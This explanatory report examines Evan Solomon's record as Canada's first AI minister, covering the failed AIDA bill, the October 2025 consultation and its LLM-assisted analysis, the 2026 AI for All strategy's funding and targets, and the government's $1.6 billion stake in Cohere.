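# Evan Solomon as Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation

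## The appointment, the office, and what Solomon and Carney said they wanted

Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation on 13 May 2025, two weeks after a federal election in which Solomon, a former broadcaster, won his first seat in Parliament. He still held the post in December 2026, when *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported his call for an international AI safety body. The job includes promoting the use of AI, supporting the Canadian firms that build it, and writing some of the law that protects people from its misuse, and these tasks can conflict.

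### What he inherited

Ottawa launched the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy in 2017 with $125 million for research and talent, and had put about $742 million into it by late 2025, according to the briefing book in *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025) from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department. The strategy's main product was three research institutes: Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton.

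A later attempt at legislation, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), failed. It was part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the privacy law for private companies. According to ISED's *Bill C-27 summary*, AIDA would have required companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and bias from "high-impact" AI systems. A new AI and Data Commissioner would have monitored the companies and could have ordered outside audits, and recklessly deploying a seriously harmful system would have been a crime.

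It was unclear which systems counted as high-impact until November 2023, when ISED (2023) sent a parliamentary committee amendments signed by François-Philippe Champagne, then industry minister. The amendments listed seven uses: employment decisions, access to services, biometric identification, the moderation and ranking of online content, health care and emergency services, court decisions, and policing. They also covered general-purpose systems, the kind behind chatbots. Developers would have had to assess and reduce risks before release, report serious incidents, and make their best efforts to ensure that people could identify machine-made text and images.

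Multinational technology companies complained that AIDA was inconsistent with the rules in other large markets, and digital rights groups complained that the government had drafted it without them. Andrew Clement, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, found from public records that the government had consulted 216 businesses and industry groups on the bill, compared with 28 academic organisations and nine civil society groups. Champagne had introduced C-27 in June 2022, and the House of Commons approved it in principle in April 2023. Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022) lists 34 committee meetings after that, the last in September 2024. The committee had still not finished when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, which formally closed the session and ended unfinished government bills, including AIDA.

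The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) survived because it never depended on the bill. The government launched it within ISED in November 2024 with $50 million over five years. It funds outside research through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, runs its own projects through the National Research Council, and tests models with its counterparts abroad. ISED describes the institute's work as research, testing and advice, and mentions no power to demand a model from a company or stop a release. Solomon therefore started with a research institute, a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies, and general privacy, copyright and criminal laws that also apply to AI.

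### The appointment and the limits of the office

Before May 2025, AI fell largely under the industry portfolio, as CKOM noted on the day of the appointment. Carney gave that portfolio to Mélanie Joly and created the new post from part of it. Solomon had hosted political programmes on CBC and CTV, and in the 1990s he co-founded *Shift*, a magazine that came to focus on internet culture. He presents *Shift* as preparation for the job. In an interview published by Nichols (2026) in *Q&A*, he compared the arrival of AI with the birth of the internet, which he had covered as a young publisher. He already knew Carney. CBC fired him in 2015 after the *Toronto Star* alleged that he had brokered art deals with people he also spoke to as a journalist, and Carney was one of them, according to MobileSyrup's *Canada gets first AI minister in new Carney cabinet*.

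The minister has no department of his own. On 13 May the cabinet assigned the departments of Industry (the legal name of ISED) and Canadian Heritage to support him (Canada Gazette, *Order Designating the Department of Industry and the Department of Canadian Heritage*, 2025). Seven weeks later it repealed that order and left him with Industry alone (Canada Gazette, *Order Designating the Department of Industry to Provide Support to the Minister*, 2025). His officials therefore work in a department that also serves Joly.

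He can still bring proposals to cabinet and sponsor bills, and the 2025 budget proposed a mandate for him to negotiate with companies that want to build data centres. He is also responsible for the Federal Economic Development Agency for Southern Ontario, one of the regional agencies through which Ottawa funds local business. That role matters to AI policy because the 2024 budget had set aside $200 million for the regional agencies to spend on AI start-ups and on the use of AI in important sectors.

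Other ministers are responsible for much of what people expect an AI minister to control. Solomon leads on privacy law for private companies. Culture Minister Marc Miller is in charge of the online harms bill, according to Narcity's *Federal government's new AI strategy will emphasize trust, minister says* (2026), and Justice Minister Sean Fraser handles criminal law, including a bill against sexual deepfakes. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee with its own minister, sets the rules for the government's own use of AI, so Solomon can recommend a chatbot to the tax agency but cannot order it to buy one.

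### What Carney asked for

Carney gave little written direction on AI. The Liberal election platform, as reproduced by the voter guide VoteMate, proposed an Office of Digital Transformation that might use AI to clear backlogs in public services. During the campaign, Carney also promised $2.5 billion for broadband and data centres. After the election, he replaced the long mandate letters his predecessor had published for each minister with one short letter to the whole cabinet (Canadian Government Executive, 2025).

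Carney mentioned AI twice in that letter, which the Office of the Prime Minister (2025) released on 21 May. He expected AI, together with new infrastructure, to open careers for millions of Canadians if they could get the training. He also wrote that government must become more productive by "deploying AI at scale". He did not name AI in any of his seven priorities, and he wrote nothing about regulating it. He asked each minister to come back with goals and measures of success. There is no public list of what Carney told Solomon to do, so Solomon's own early statements matter more than a new minister's speeches usually do.

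### The speech of June 2025

Solomon gave his first speech as minister on 10 June 2025, in Ottawa, at a conference of the think tank Canada 2020. He said the government would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and towards the economic benefits of AI. He named four priorities: scaling up the Canadian industry, driving adoption (the use of AI by businesses, public services and individuals), building public trust, and securing sovereignty, by which the government means Canadian control over the computing, data and models the country relies on.

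Solomon was most concrete about government purchasing. Hemmadi (2025), in *Ottawa will spend big to back Canadian AI, Solomon says*, reported that he wanted government contracts to go to Canadian firms, and that he mentioned Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models, and Ada, which makes customer-service agents. The tax agency or the immigration department could use such tools to answer the public faster. A federal contract would also help a start-up raise money abroad, because investors would see it as a mark of quality. This would require the government to "invest billions of dollars". The previous government had already committed $2 billion of that money to compute, meaning the chips, data centres and cloud services on which AI runs.

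Solomon was less clear about AIDA. He said the bill was "not gone", but that the government would have to re-examine it. Legally the bill was gone, so he can only have meant that its contents might return. New rules would come in steps, starting with privacy and data protection. Canada would not write its own rules while other countries held back, because "the United States and China have no desire to buy into any constraint". He also ruled out another large consultation, and BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation* quotes him calling the idea of studying the matter at length and then acting alone a "waste of time". He compared innovation to a bronco and said the government should not try to saddle it, only make sure that it "doesn't kick people in the face".

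Industry liked most of this. Adithya Rao of Scale AI, a federally funded body that promotes AI in business, wrote that a shift from regulation to adoption was exactly what the sector needed. Benjamin Bergen, who led the lobby group Council of Canadian Innovators, welcomed the approach but said adoption alone would not be enough, because the larger gains go to the countries whose companies sell the tools. Mike Murchison, who ran Ada, one of the two firms Solomon had praised, complained in a policy memo that fear of risk was holding Canada back. Yet in the same memo he asked the government to reintroduce Bill C-27, with added provisions to promote access to AI.

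### Does the argument support lighter regulation?

Solomon's argument can be pieced together from these statements. Canadian productivity is weak, and AI could raise it; he spoke of a gain of up to eight percent of gross domestic product. Large companies already use AI, but small and medium-sized ones mostly do not. Many Canadians do not trust it, and the country depends on foreign, chiefly American, suppliers for its most important parts. Government should therefore buy, fund and promote Canadian AI, and limit rules that might slow it down.

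The size of the gain is uncertain. BetaKit compared the eight percent figure with a National Bureau of Economic Research study of 7,000 workplaces, which found only limited productivity gains from chatbots. Even if the gain is real, the argument for lighter regulation needs a further step beyond its premises, and some of those premises support it more than others.

Low use among small firms is a reason for tax credits, training and public contracts. It justifies fewer rules only if rules keep firms away, and Canada had no AI law in 2025 because AIDA never came into force. The prospect of a law could deter investment too, and that was a fair worry for a developer like Cohere, which would have carried the duties on general-purpose systems. It is much less plausible that this prospect deterred a small manufacturer that wants help with its invoices, a task outside all seven of the bill's high-impact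 uses. AIDA also does not explain why federal agencies were slow to buy AI, because the bill did not regulate the government's own use.

Low public trust in AI is, if anything, a reason to legislate. Champagne, the previous industry minister, argued in 2023 that AIDA should pass quickly because Canadians would struggle to trust AI systems without a law and legal uncertainty would put off investors. Trust and investment are also two of Solomon's concerns. Canada has never had such a law, so whether one would have raised trust is a guess.

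Solomon's best argument is that Canada depends on foreign suppliers, but it supports a narrower conclusion than he drew. If a mid-sized market imposes unusual duties, suppliers may skip it or serve it last, and its own start-ups may move away. This is a good reason to match the rules of allies. Champagne's amendments had tried to do that by bringing AIDA closer to the European Union's AI Act and to definitions from the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. By June 2025 the United States had lost interest in such rules, which weakened the case for a law that only Canada has, but not for one shared with Europe. Solomon said at a conference in Paris the same week that Canada and Europe should work together on AI.

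Sovereignty also requires law, because control over data consists largely of enforceable rules about who may do what with it. Spending alone can leave Canada dependent on foreign companies. For example, Cohere's share of the compute funds, up to $240 million, was to pay for capacity in a data centre that CoreWeave, an American company, was building in Canada.

### How his wording changed

Speeches show the priorities a minister wants to be seen to have, but they are a poor guide to what the government will do next. In June 2025 Solomon ruled out a large consultation, but in October the government held one that drew more than 11,000 submissions. In December ISED was still promising the new national AI strategy by the end of 2025, but Carney didn't launch it until 4 June 2026. Solomon's statements on regulation are still worth following because the place he gave it in his argument changed.

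By 23 January 2026, when he spoke to reporters at a cabinet retreat in Quebec City, Solomon had reversed the order. He now said that legislation would help build trust, trust would drive adoption, and jobs would follow. *AI legislation & investment are key to a safe sovereign country* (Brooke, 2026) quotes him on the government's plan for "a safe sovereign country", but the claim that legislation is key to it is the headline's fair paraphrase. Part of the reason for the change was that the privacy commissioner was investigating the social network X over deepfakes. Solomon called sharing sexual images without consent a form of violence. He also said he was very interested in a "right to deletion", which would let people have their data erased.

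On 2 June 2026, two days before the strategy came out, he called trust "absolutely vital" and described the coming privacy and online harms bills as an important part of building it. Don Davies, parliamentary leader of the New Democratic Party, told reporters the same day that the government was "asleep at the switch" and that AI remained completely unregulated. That was an overstatement, because general laws already applied to AI, but no federal statute dealt with it specifically.

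The last of these statements is a long interview with BetaKit, which released it as a podcast on 1 July and as edited text on 9 July. Solomon now defended promoting AI as a matter of fairness, comparing it with rural broadband and pencils in schools, and added that the government should also try to reduce the risks for everybody. In *Minister Evan Solomon on Canada's AI strategy, sovereignty, and social media* (Soltys, 2026), he said that "either we make the rules here, or we follow someone else's." A year earlier he had said that weak rules abroad were a reason for Canada to hold back on making its own.

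The subjects Solomon wanted to regulate changed much less than the reasons he gave. In June 2025 he focused on privacy and personal data. By the following summer he had added protecting children and acting against sexual deepfakes, much of it in Miller's and Fraser's bills. He did not propose in any of these reported remarks to bring back AIDA's central duty, which would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of a powerful system before releasing it.

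## The October 2025 consultation and the AI Strategy Task Force

On 24 September 2025, three months after ruling out another large consultation, Solomon announced one at the ALL IN conference in Montréal. He said that Canada "can't afford to wait" for a new AI strategy and that he would give a task force 30 days to help shape it. The task force would report in November and the strategy would follow by the end of the year, according to BetaKit's *Canada will update AI strategy a year ahead of schedule* (2025). He asked the members to consult their own networks and come back with "bold, practical" ideas, as Global News reported in *Ottawa planning 'refreshed' AI strategy, minister says* (2025). The government also ran an online questionnaire, open to anyone, from 1 to 31 October, and called the whole exercise a "national sprint".

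The task force and the questionnaire covered the same eight themes. The table combines the membership list in ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* with the questions in ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the official summary of the results.

| Theme | Members | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Research and talent | 4 | 4 |
| Adoption by industry and governments | 3 | 3 |
| Commercialisation | 3 | 3 |
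| Scaling companies and attracting investment | 4 | 4 |
| Safe AI systems and public trust | 4 | 3 |
| Education and skills | 4 | 3 |
| Infrastructure | 3 | 3 |
| Security | 3 | 3 |

Judging by their listed affiliations, twelve of the 28 members work for or advise companies, including Cohere, the Royal Bank of Canada, the consultancy CGI and the venture capital firm Inovia. Seven members work at universities and one is a student. The other eight come from organisations including a lobby group for technology firms, a programme for start-ups, the Canadian Union of Public Employees, the First Nations Technology Council and LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design.

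Four people advised on safety and public trust: Mary Wells, dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo; Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of Cohere; Taylor Owen, who directs the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University; and Doyin Adeyemi, a law and business student at the University of Toronto who joined in mid-October. Cohere develops the kind of system that new safety rules would cover. Sam Ramadori, co-president of LawZero, was in the security group instead.

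### Who answered

More than 11,300 respondents gave about 64,600 answers, making this the largest public consultation ISED had ever held. Respondents averaged fewer than six answers each, so most people skipped most of the 26 questions. The 28 task force members wrote 32 reports, and ISED also received close to 300 letters and policy papers that did not follow the questionnaire.

About 83% of respondents answered as individuals and 17% for an organisation. Just over half identified as interested Canadians, 19% represented businesses, and 13% were academics or researchers. Only 1,860 people, about a sixth of the total, named the sector they work in. Of these, 35% chose information technology, 20% professional, scientific and technical services, 15% arts and entertainment, 13% academia, 12% health care, and 12% small or medium-sized business. The sector counts in ISED's table add up to 2,773,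 so people could evidently choose more than one. ISED's web page *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* gives nearly the same sector percentages right after its total of 11,000 participants, with no note that they exclude the five-sixths who named no sector.

These figures describe the people who responded, not Canadians as a whole. Unlike an opinion poll, which selects or weights respondents to resemble the population, an open consultation includes whoever chooses to respond, and people with a job, a grievance or a business at stake are more likely to do so. A larger response reduces random error but not this bias. Quebec, for example, has more than a fifth of Canada's population but accounted for 7.6% of the 3,132 respondents who gave a location for their organisation. Tech Policy Press' *Canada Needs Independent Researchers to Get AI Policy Right* also pointed out that people could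 submit anonymously, so a company could have generated fake submissions in bulk. There is no evidence that any company did so.

Polls are a better source on national opinion than the consultation. Abacus Data found in 2025 that 61% of Canadians saw AI as a threat to jobs, privacy and social stability, and that 52% did not trust the federal government to oversee it in a way that protects the public (BetaKit, *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*). A consultation can still bring up arguments and cases that officials had not thought of, even if its respondents are not typical of the public.

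### How ISED used language models to read the answers

ISED first ran the answers through SimpleSurvey, a Canadian survey tool that picks out keywords, topics and sentiment. It then built what it called a classification pipeline from four language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models cleaned up the answers and sorted them into a fixed set of themes and subthemes. ISED processed the task force reports the same way. It then drafted its summary partly from the models' output, paraphrasing some of it and copying some word for word.

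ISED said that people checked the work at several stages and made sure the pipeline categorized at least 90% of responses correctly. ISED also consulted outside researchers on the method. It called the result "unbiased" and said it came months sooner than a traditional analysis would have.

The 90% figure is hard to interpret because ISED did not explain how it judged success. If the figure applies to all 64,600 answers, as many as 6,500 could have been put in the wrong category. Random errors would do little harm, but errors that repeatedly classified a minority view as a more common one could hide it. ISED also did not publish its prompts or mark which passages of the summary a model had written.

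The more serious omission is that ISED's summary, published in early February 2026, gave no numbers for any opinion. It reported that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract and keep AI talent, and that many worried about premature deployment, privacy, job losses and the environment. A reader can't tell whether 500 or 5,000 people held a given view. When BetaKit later asked how ISED had weighted the responses, the minister's office referred it to the summary and the published data without answering the question.

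In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, University of Alberta political scientist Blair Attard-Frost objected to the whole procedure, arguing that the government could not build trust in AI with an analysis nobody could check. Attard-Frost also noted that three of the four models came from American companies. Respondents could not opt out of having the models process their answers, and ISED did not say whether any data had left the country, even though the government had made data sovereignty a priority.

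ISED did publish the answers themselves, with names removed, and all the task force reports. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, gave it credit for that in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*. She thought governments probably already used such tools on consultations without disclosing it, and observed that ISED's openness had allowed critics to test its conclusions.

*We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, published by BetaKit in April 2026, searched the public's answers for lists of words that its journalists had drawn up for several themes. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. Among narrower themes, ethical harms appeared in 32%, environmental harms in 27% and productivity in 21%. Productivity was central to Solomon's case for AI, but it came up less often than environmental harms, which none of the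 26 questions mentioned.

Counting words is an imprecise way to measure opinion, though. BetaKit counted "privacy" as a sign of concern about harm, but someone who complains that privacy rules hold back start-ups uses the same word. "Environment" is even less reliable, because one of the questions asked about the "business enabling environment" and some respondents will have repeated the phrase. The count supports the conclusion that harms were a major subject in the answers. It can't show that Canadians are evenly divided, as BetaKit's headline suggested, because the respondents were not a representative sample of Canadians.

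### What the task force members advised

A BetaKit reporter read all 348 pages of the 32 task force reports and listed each member's main proposals in *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* (2026). Most members agreed that Canada is good at AI research, poor at turning it into business, and short of compute and capital. Many wanted the government to buy more Canadian AI and to back a few national champions. Patrick Pichette, a partner at Inovia, which is an investor in Cohere, named Cohere as one such champion.

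The members disagreed about whether Canada needed new AI safety laws. Wells wanted to sort uses of AI by risk, as the European Union's AI Act does, and to ban those whose dangers are too severe or too poorly understood. She also called for human checks on AI agents that do critical work, and for an independent regulator or ombudsman to monitor the government's use of AI. She said people under 18 should not be allowed to use AI companions, according to *Members of AI task force call for safety regulations* (Osman, 2026). Adeyemi also took the European law as a model for "no go areas", and proposed an audit of AI across the federal government and a law like California's on chatbot safety for young people.

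Owen's *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* had the most detailed plan. He proposed reviving two bills that Parliament had never passed, one on online harms and one on privacy, and extending them to AI. A new Digital Safety Commission could demand data from companies, audit their algorithms, and impose orders and penalties. Providers would have to assess and reduce systemic risks before and after releasing a system. This requirement is close to the central duty in AIDA, although Owen thought Canada could manage without a general AI law at first and might need one later.

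Daniel Debow, who chairs the advocacy group Build Canada and advised on adoption, took the opposite view, urging Solomon not to revive AIDA and to "avoid new regulations", which he thought would discourage companies from using AI. Ottawa should apply its existing privacy and security laws, and any new rules it had to write should be light and ready within six months, The Logic reported. Pineau was closer to Debow than to her three colleagues on the safety theme. She too wanted to start from existing laws, with a new unit to coordinate AI policy across departments. She warned that Canada would lose investments unless it addressed "negative public sentiment" towards AI, which treats distrust chiefly as an obstacle to growth, whereas Owen thought the harms justified much of that distrust.

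Few of the proposals on BetaKit's list deal with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Those from Shelly Bruce of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, came closest. She suggested that Canada add security to the remit of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, host the next large international meeting on AI safety, and set up an international secretariat. Ramadori's main proposals were a coalition of middle powers that would pool money, compute and research, and a public fund for AI with both civilian and military uses.

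### Did the official summary hide the disagreement?

In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Michael Geist argued that officials had softened blunt advice until every goal looked compatible with every other. Some task force members had written that slow procurement was holding Canada back and that grants shielded weak firms from the market. Some wanted to regulate quickly, while others feared that broad rules would put Canadian companies at a disadvantage. In the official version, he wrote, trust had become a settled objective.

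Geist had also used AI, uploading the reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and comparing their summaries with ISED's, so his evidence had some of the weaknesses he was complaining about. Two days later, BetaKit's reporter, who had personally read the reports, described varied and sometimes conflicting suggestions, which supports Geist's main point. ISED reported "widespread support" for safeguards and tiered risk assessments but did not mention that a member had advised against any new regulation. Geist went too far on procurement, because ISED did write about "risk-averse purchasing behaviours" and bureaucratic obstacles in government.

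Scassa found a similar softening in how ISED summarized the public's answers. The summary includes calls for strict regulation, penalties and liability laws, but ISED concluded that trust depends on transparency and "robust governance", supported by certification, independent audits and education. Scassa argued that without a law behind them, these tools amount to self-regulation, and that this consensus was convenient for a government already heading that way. Her reading of the passage on trust is fair. However, the conclusion does mention strict liability laws, though only under security, and ISED's introduction lists risk-based regulation among the key themes.

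### The objections to the process

Many critics had judged the consultation before any results came in. Scassa, in *Consultation on Canada's New AI Strategy*, called the sprint "a mad rush to a largely predetermined conclusion". She wrote that a month was too short for small organisations and people with full-time jobs, and that the press release pointed the public to what appeared to be the wrong government website. She also worried about asking task force members to consult their networks, because it sounded like insider networking and the conversations would probably leave no records to request under the access to information law.

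Solomon replied that technology would not wait and that the sprint was open to everyone. Some academics agreed with him about the pace. In *Experts say Ottawa's new AI task force is skewed towards industry* (2025), University of Waterloo economist Joel Blit told The Canadian Press that he liked the urgency because Canada was slow to adopt new technology, though he too noticed the tilt towards industry. The hurry saved very little time. Critics had asked for an extension to 2 February 2026, ISED published its summary that same week, and the strategy took another four months.

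Scassa objected that the task force had no experts on labour or the environment and only three people working on safety. A spokesperson for Solomon later described it as "a diverse group of folks" from across the country and across sectors. The final list includes a union researcher, under education and skills, and a fourth member on safety, but still nobody from the arts. Arts representatives told a parliamentary committee that they were disappointed to be left out.

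The fourth safety adviser, a Black law student named Adeyemi, joined after a separate protest. None of the original 27 members was Black, although facial recognition and predictive policing have done particular harm to Black people. Gideon Christian, who studies racial bias in AI at the University of Calgary, wrote in Policy Options (2025) that he asked the minister's office about this and was told that no member had confirmed identifying as Black. On 15 October he and 59 others sent Carney and Solomon an open letter, and the government added Adeyemi to the list the same day. Christian told CBA National, in *A clear act of tokenism*, that this was not real representation, since Canada had many established Black experts and the government had appointed none of them. He was criticizing the government's choice, not the student. Adeyemi's report, with its audit and list of prohibited uses, was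 more specific about safety than most.

The largest protest was an open letter from civil society groups and academics, including Amnesty International's Canadian sections and Ronald Deibert, director of the digital rights laboratory Citizen Lab. It had more than 150 signatories in the autumn and 275 by March 2026. In *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy*, published by the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, the signatories demanded a later deadline, a more representative task force and a rewritten questionnaire. They considered the questions leading and too focused on business.

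The wording of the questions largely supports them. The government asked how to help Canadian AI companies "own the podium" and how government and industry could "accelerate responsible uptake". It did not ask whether there were places where Canada should not use AI, and its questions did not mention job losses, copyright or data centres' use of energy and water. But it did ask directly what regulations were needed, and because people answered in their own words, many raised the missing subjects anyway.

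The signatories refused to take part, so the responses that ISED analysed and BetaKit counted left out the views of some of the best-informed critics. ISED's analysis and BetaKit's count therefore probably understate the concern about harms among organisations that follow AI closely. A second campaign, which Future of Good covered in *Canada's AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council*, tried instead to improve the process by adding a council for civil society.

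The boycotters launched their own People's Consultation on AI on 21 January 2026, with guides for local discussion groups. It ran until 23 March, and a week later Cynthia Khoo of Citizen Lab sent the results to Carney, Joly and Solomon. There were 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). Several dealt with lost jobs and income, and one group suggested taxing companies that profit from AI. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association asked for compulsory human rights assessments of public-sector AI and for openness about its use in immigration, policing and national security. Others pointed to the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account but had not told the police. The People's Consultation drew few submissions, nearly all from people already worried about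 AI, so it is no better a measure of public opinion than the official exercise. The minister's office told BetaKit in April that it was still working to involve underrepresented groups and regions, but Solomon was already describing the strategy as "ready to go".

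## The AI for All strategy, its delivery so far and the response of industry

Carney launched AI for All, the new national strategy, on 4 June 2026, five months after the deadline Solomon had set. Some of the work went ahead before the launch. Canada and Germany founded a technology alliance in February, and in May the government announced the first awards from its AI Compute Access Fund, which pays part of what small and medium-sized firms spend on compute. Nichols (2026), in *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access*, reported that the fund's call for proposals had closed in July 2025, ten months before the government named the first 44 recipients.

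### The reasoning and the six pillars

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) argues that Canadians will benefit from AI only if they use it, and will use it only if they trust it. Even then, it argues, much of the benefit will go abroad unless Canada controls some of the technology. Solomon had named the same elements a year earlier, but the strategy put trust first, calling it "the north star of this strategy".

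ISED grouped its measures under six pillars: protection from harm, skills, adoption by businesses and public services, sovereign infrastructure, the growth of Canadian AI companies, and alliances abroad. It also chose five priority sectors: health, energy and natural resources, transportation, agriculture, and manufacturing with robotics.

Trust has less effect on whether businesses adopt AI than ISED suggests. ISED cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI and 44th for training, and concludes that low trust and low literacy are "the binding constraints". But it also cites Statistics Canada's finding that 78% of the firms not using AI don't see how it would help with the goods or services they provide, which ISED calls "a translation problem". A better privacy law would not lead firms with no use for AI to buy it.

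In ISED's international comparison, about 8% of small and medium-sized businesses in Canada have adopted AI, compared with 26% in Germany and 18% in France, where the European Union's AI Act applies. The comparison also weakens the argument that rules keep small firms away from AI, because the prospect of the Act evidently did not stop German and French firms from adopting it. The figures don't show that regulation helps, since the Act takes effect in stages.

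### New money and old money

ISED carried over most of the strategy's money from the 2025 budget and existing programmes. The table separates these sums from those ISED presented as new.

| Purpose | New in June 2026 | Existing or announced earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | $700 million for the Compute Access Fund | More than $2 billion for AI compute |
| Capital for companies | $500 million for a Canadian Tech Growth Fund | $1.75 billion to stimulate venture capital |
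| Adoption by businesses | $500 million through the regional agencies | $500 million in financing from the Business Development Bank |
| Health | $200 million for a health mission; $200 million for two data projects | None listed |
| Turning research into products | $130 million for the national AI institutes | $159 million for help with intellectual property |
| Skills and talent | $30 million for digital lessons in schools | $1.7 billion to attract talent; $50 million for the federal Job Bank |
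| Culture | $50 million for creators who use AI | None listed |
| AI safety | $50 million for CAISI | CAISI's original $50 million |

The new sums add up to about $2.4 billion and the older ones to more than $6 billion. The new total may include $200 million twice, because the health mission costs the same as the two health data projects combined and ISED did not explain whether this is the same money.

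The growth fund was the clearest change of policy. It allows the government to buy shares in promising AI companies. ISED noted that France, Japan and the United States already do this. The health mission's aims include shortening emergency room waits and reducing doctors' paperwork. Other sectors will get missions later.

ISED gave no cost for two of the strategy's biggest promises, a "world-leading" public supercomputer due by 2031 and an AI agent for every college and university student. It was also still finalising partnerships for large data centres, whose capacity is measured by the electrical power they can draw. The partners had proposed 850 megawatts by 2030 and could later expand to 2.3 gigawatts, at a cost "in the tens of billions".

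### Can 60% of businesses use AI by 2034?

In AI for All, the government promised that 60% of businesses would have adopted AI by 2034, up from 12% in mid-2025. Adoption would have to rise by an average of about 5.3 percentage points a year for nine years. It rose slightly faster than that in the year to mid-2025, from 6.1% to 12.2%, according to Statistics Canada. But only 14.5% of businesses planned to use AI by mid-2026. If exactly that many did, adoption would have to rise by about 5.7 points a year from then on.

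The later years look harder than the early ones. If 88% of businesses do not use AI and 78% of those see no benefit in it, then about 69% of all businesses are unconvinced. Even if every other business adopted AI, the total would reach only 31%. To get to 60%, the government would have to win over about two in five of the unconvinced. They may change their minds as the tools improve, and software suppliers will add AI to products these firms already buy. Grants and training are less likely to persuade an owner who sees no use for AI.

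Progress towards the target also depends on how adoption is defined. The 12% figure covers businesses that used AI to produce goods or deliver services over the previous year, while the target more loosely covers those that "will have adopted AI tools". Nearly half the owners of small and medium-sized firms have already experimented with generative AI, so counting such experiments as adoption would bring the target much closer without any change in how firms work.

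ISED puts AI adoption at 12% among all businesses and 8% among small and medium-sized ones. These figures must come from different measures. Small and medium-sized businesses make up 99% of the total, so even if every large company used AI, overall adoption could not exceed 9% by the measure that produced the 8% figure. The government has not fixed the measure it will use in 2034.

### The forecasts of jobs and growth

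ISED published no method for its forecast of 250,000 jobs by 2031. In one passage it promises "up to" that many and in another "over" that many. It counts about 150,000 jobs directly tied to AI today, so the forecast would take the total to around 400,000. It acknowledges that entry-level roles are shrinking but doesn't estimate how many jobs AI will eliminate. The forecast therefore covers only jobs created, and employment could grow by much less or even fall.

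The strategy also promises up to 90,000 jobs and work placements for young people. Half are to come from Canada Summer Jobs and the Student Work Placement Program, existing schemes that mostly offer temporary work.

ISED expects AI to help raise GDP by 3%, which it values at nearly $200 billion, but 3% of Canada's annual GDP of a little over $3 trillion is about $100 billion. The larger figure could be a total over several years, but ISED did not present it as one, and the Prime Minister repeated it in the launch announcement without explanation.

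A 3% gain would not prove that the strategy had worked either, because ISED cites forecasts that AI will raise labour productivity by 0.3% to 1.1% a year "even before the Strategy's impacts". At the middle of that range, output per worker would rise by 3% in less than five years without the strategy. The 3% figure is at least more cautious than the 8% Solomon mentioned in June 2025.

### Cohere and the alliance with Germany

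ISED calls its approach to infrastructure "build-partner-buy". Canada will build the most important capabilities at home where it can, and otherwise share them with allies or buy them on the market. ISED did not specify which capabilities are important enough to build, so the approach rules out very little.

Cohere is the main company the government wants to build up. The strategy describes it as one of a handful of companies in the world that develop frontier models, and commits the government to keeping such a company in Canada and helping it export. Cohere's chief AI officer and a partner at one of Cohere's investors had served on Solomon's task force.

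On 29 October 2026, Carney went much further than the strategy by announcing that Ottawa would buy up to $1.6 billion of Cohere's shares, more than three times the size of the growth fund. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), the government will pay in stages and Cohere will report regularly on its commitments. By 2030 the company must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least $1.7 billion to computing infrastructure there. It must also keep its incorporation and headquarters in Canada, invest in research partnerships and continue to work with CAISI.

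The purchase is part of a late financing round that Cohere expects could reach $7 billion, Potter (2026) reported in *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise to stay*. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, called it "a vote of confidence in Canada's ability to build world leading technology". Trinh (2026) reported in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI, what that means* that the company was valued at $36 billion and had 300 customers, twenty times as many as a year before. Its customers include the Royal Bank of Canada, Fujitsu and the German submarine maker TKMS.

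At that valuation, $1.6 billion buys a little over 4% of Cohere. A stake that small gives the government a share of any profit but little control, so its influence depends on the conditions of the investment. The published conditions require Cohere to keep its headquarters in Canada but do not limit foreign ownership. Its backers already include the American chipmaker Nvidia and Germany's Schwarz Group.

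The public can't judge the rest of the deal because its terms are confidential. In an interview Nichols published on 27 November, Solomon explained why taxpayers should not expect to learn more. Confidentiality is normal when private investors buy shares together, but it is harder to defend when the buyer also intends to be a major customer for Canadian AI and writes the privacy law that the seller must follow. The government replies that, unlike a grant, this is a commercial investment on which Canadians can earn a return. François-Philippe Champagne, now finance minister, wants more such investments. Nichols (2026), in *Finance Minister calls Cohere the "poster child" for government investment*, reported that he expects the state to play a larger role in creating domestic "champions".

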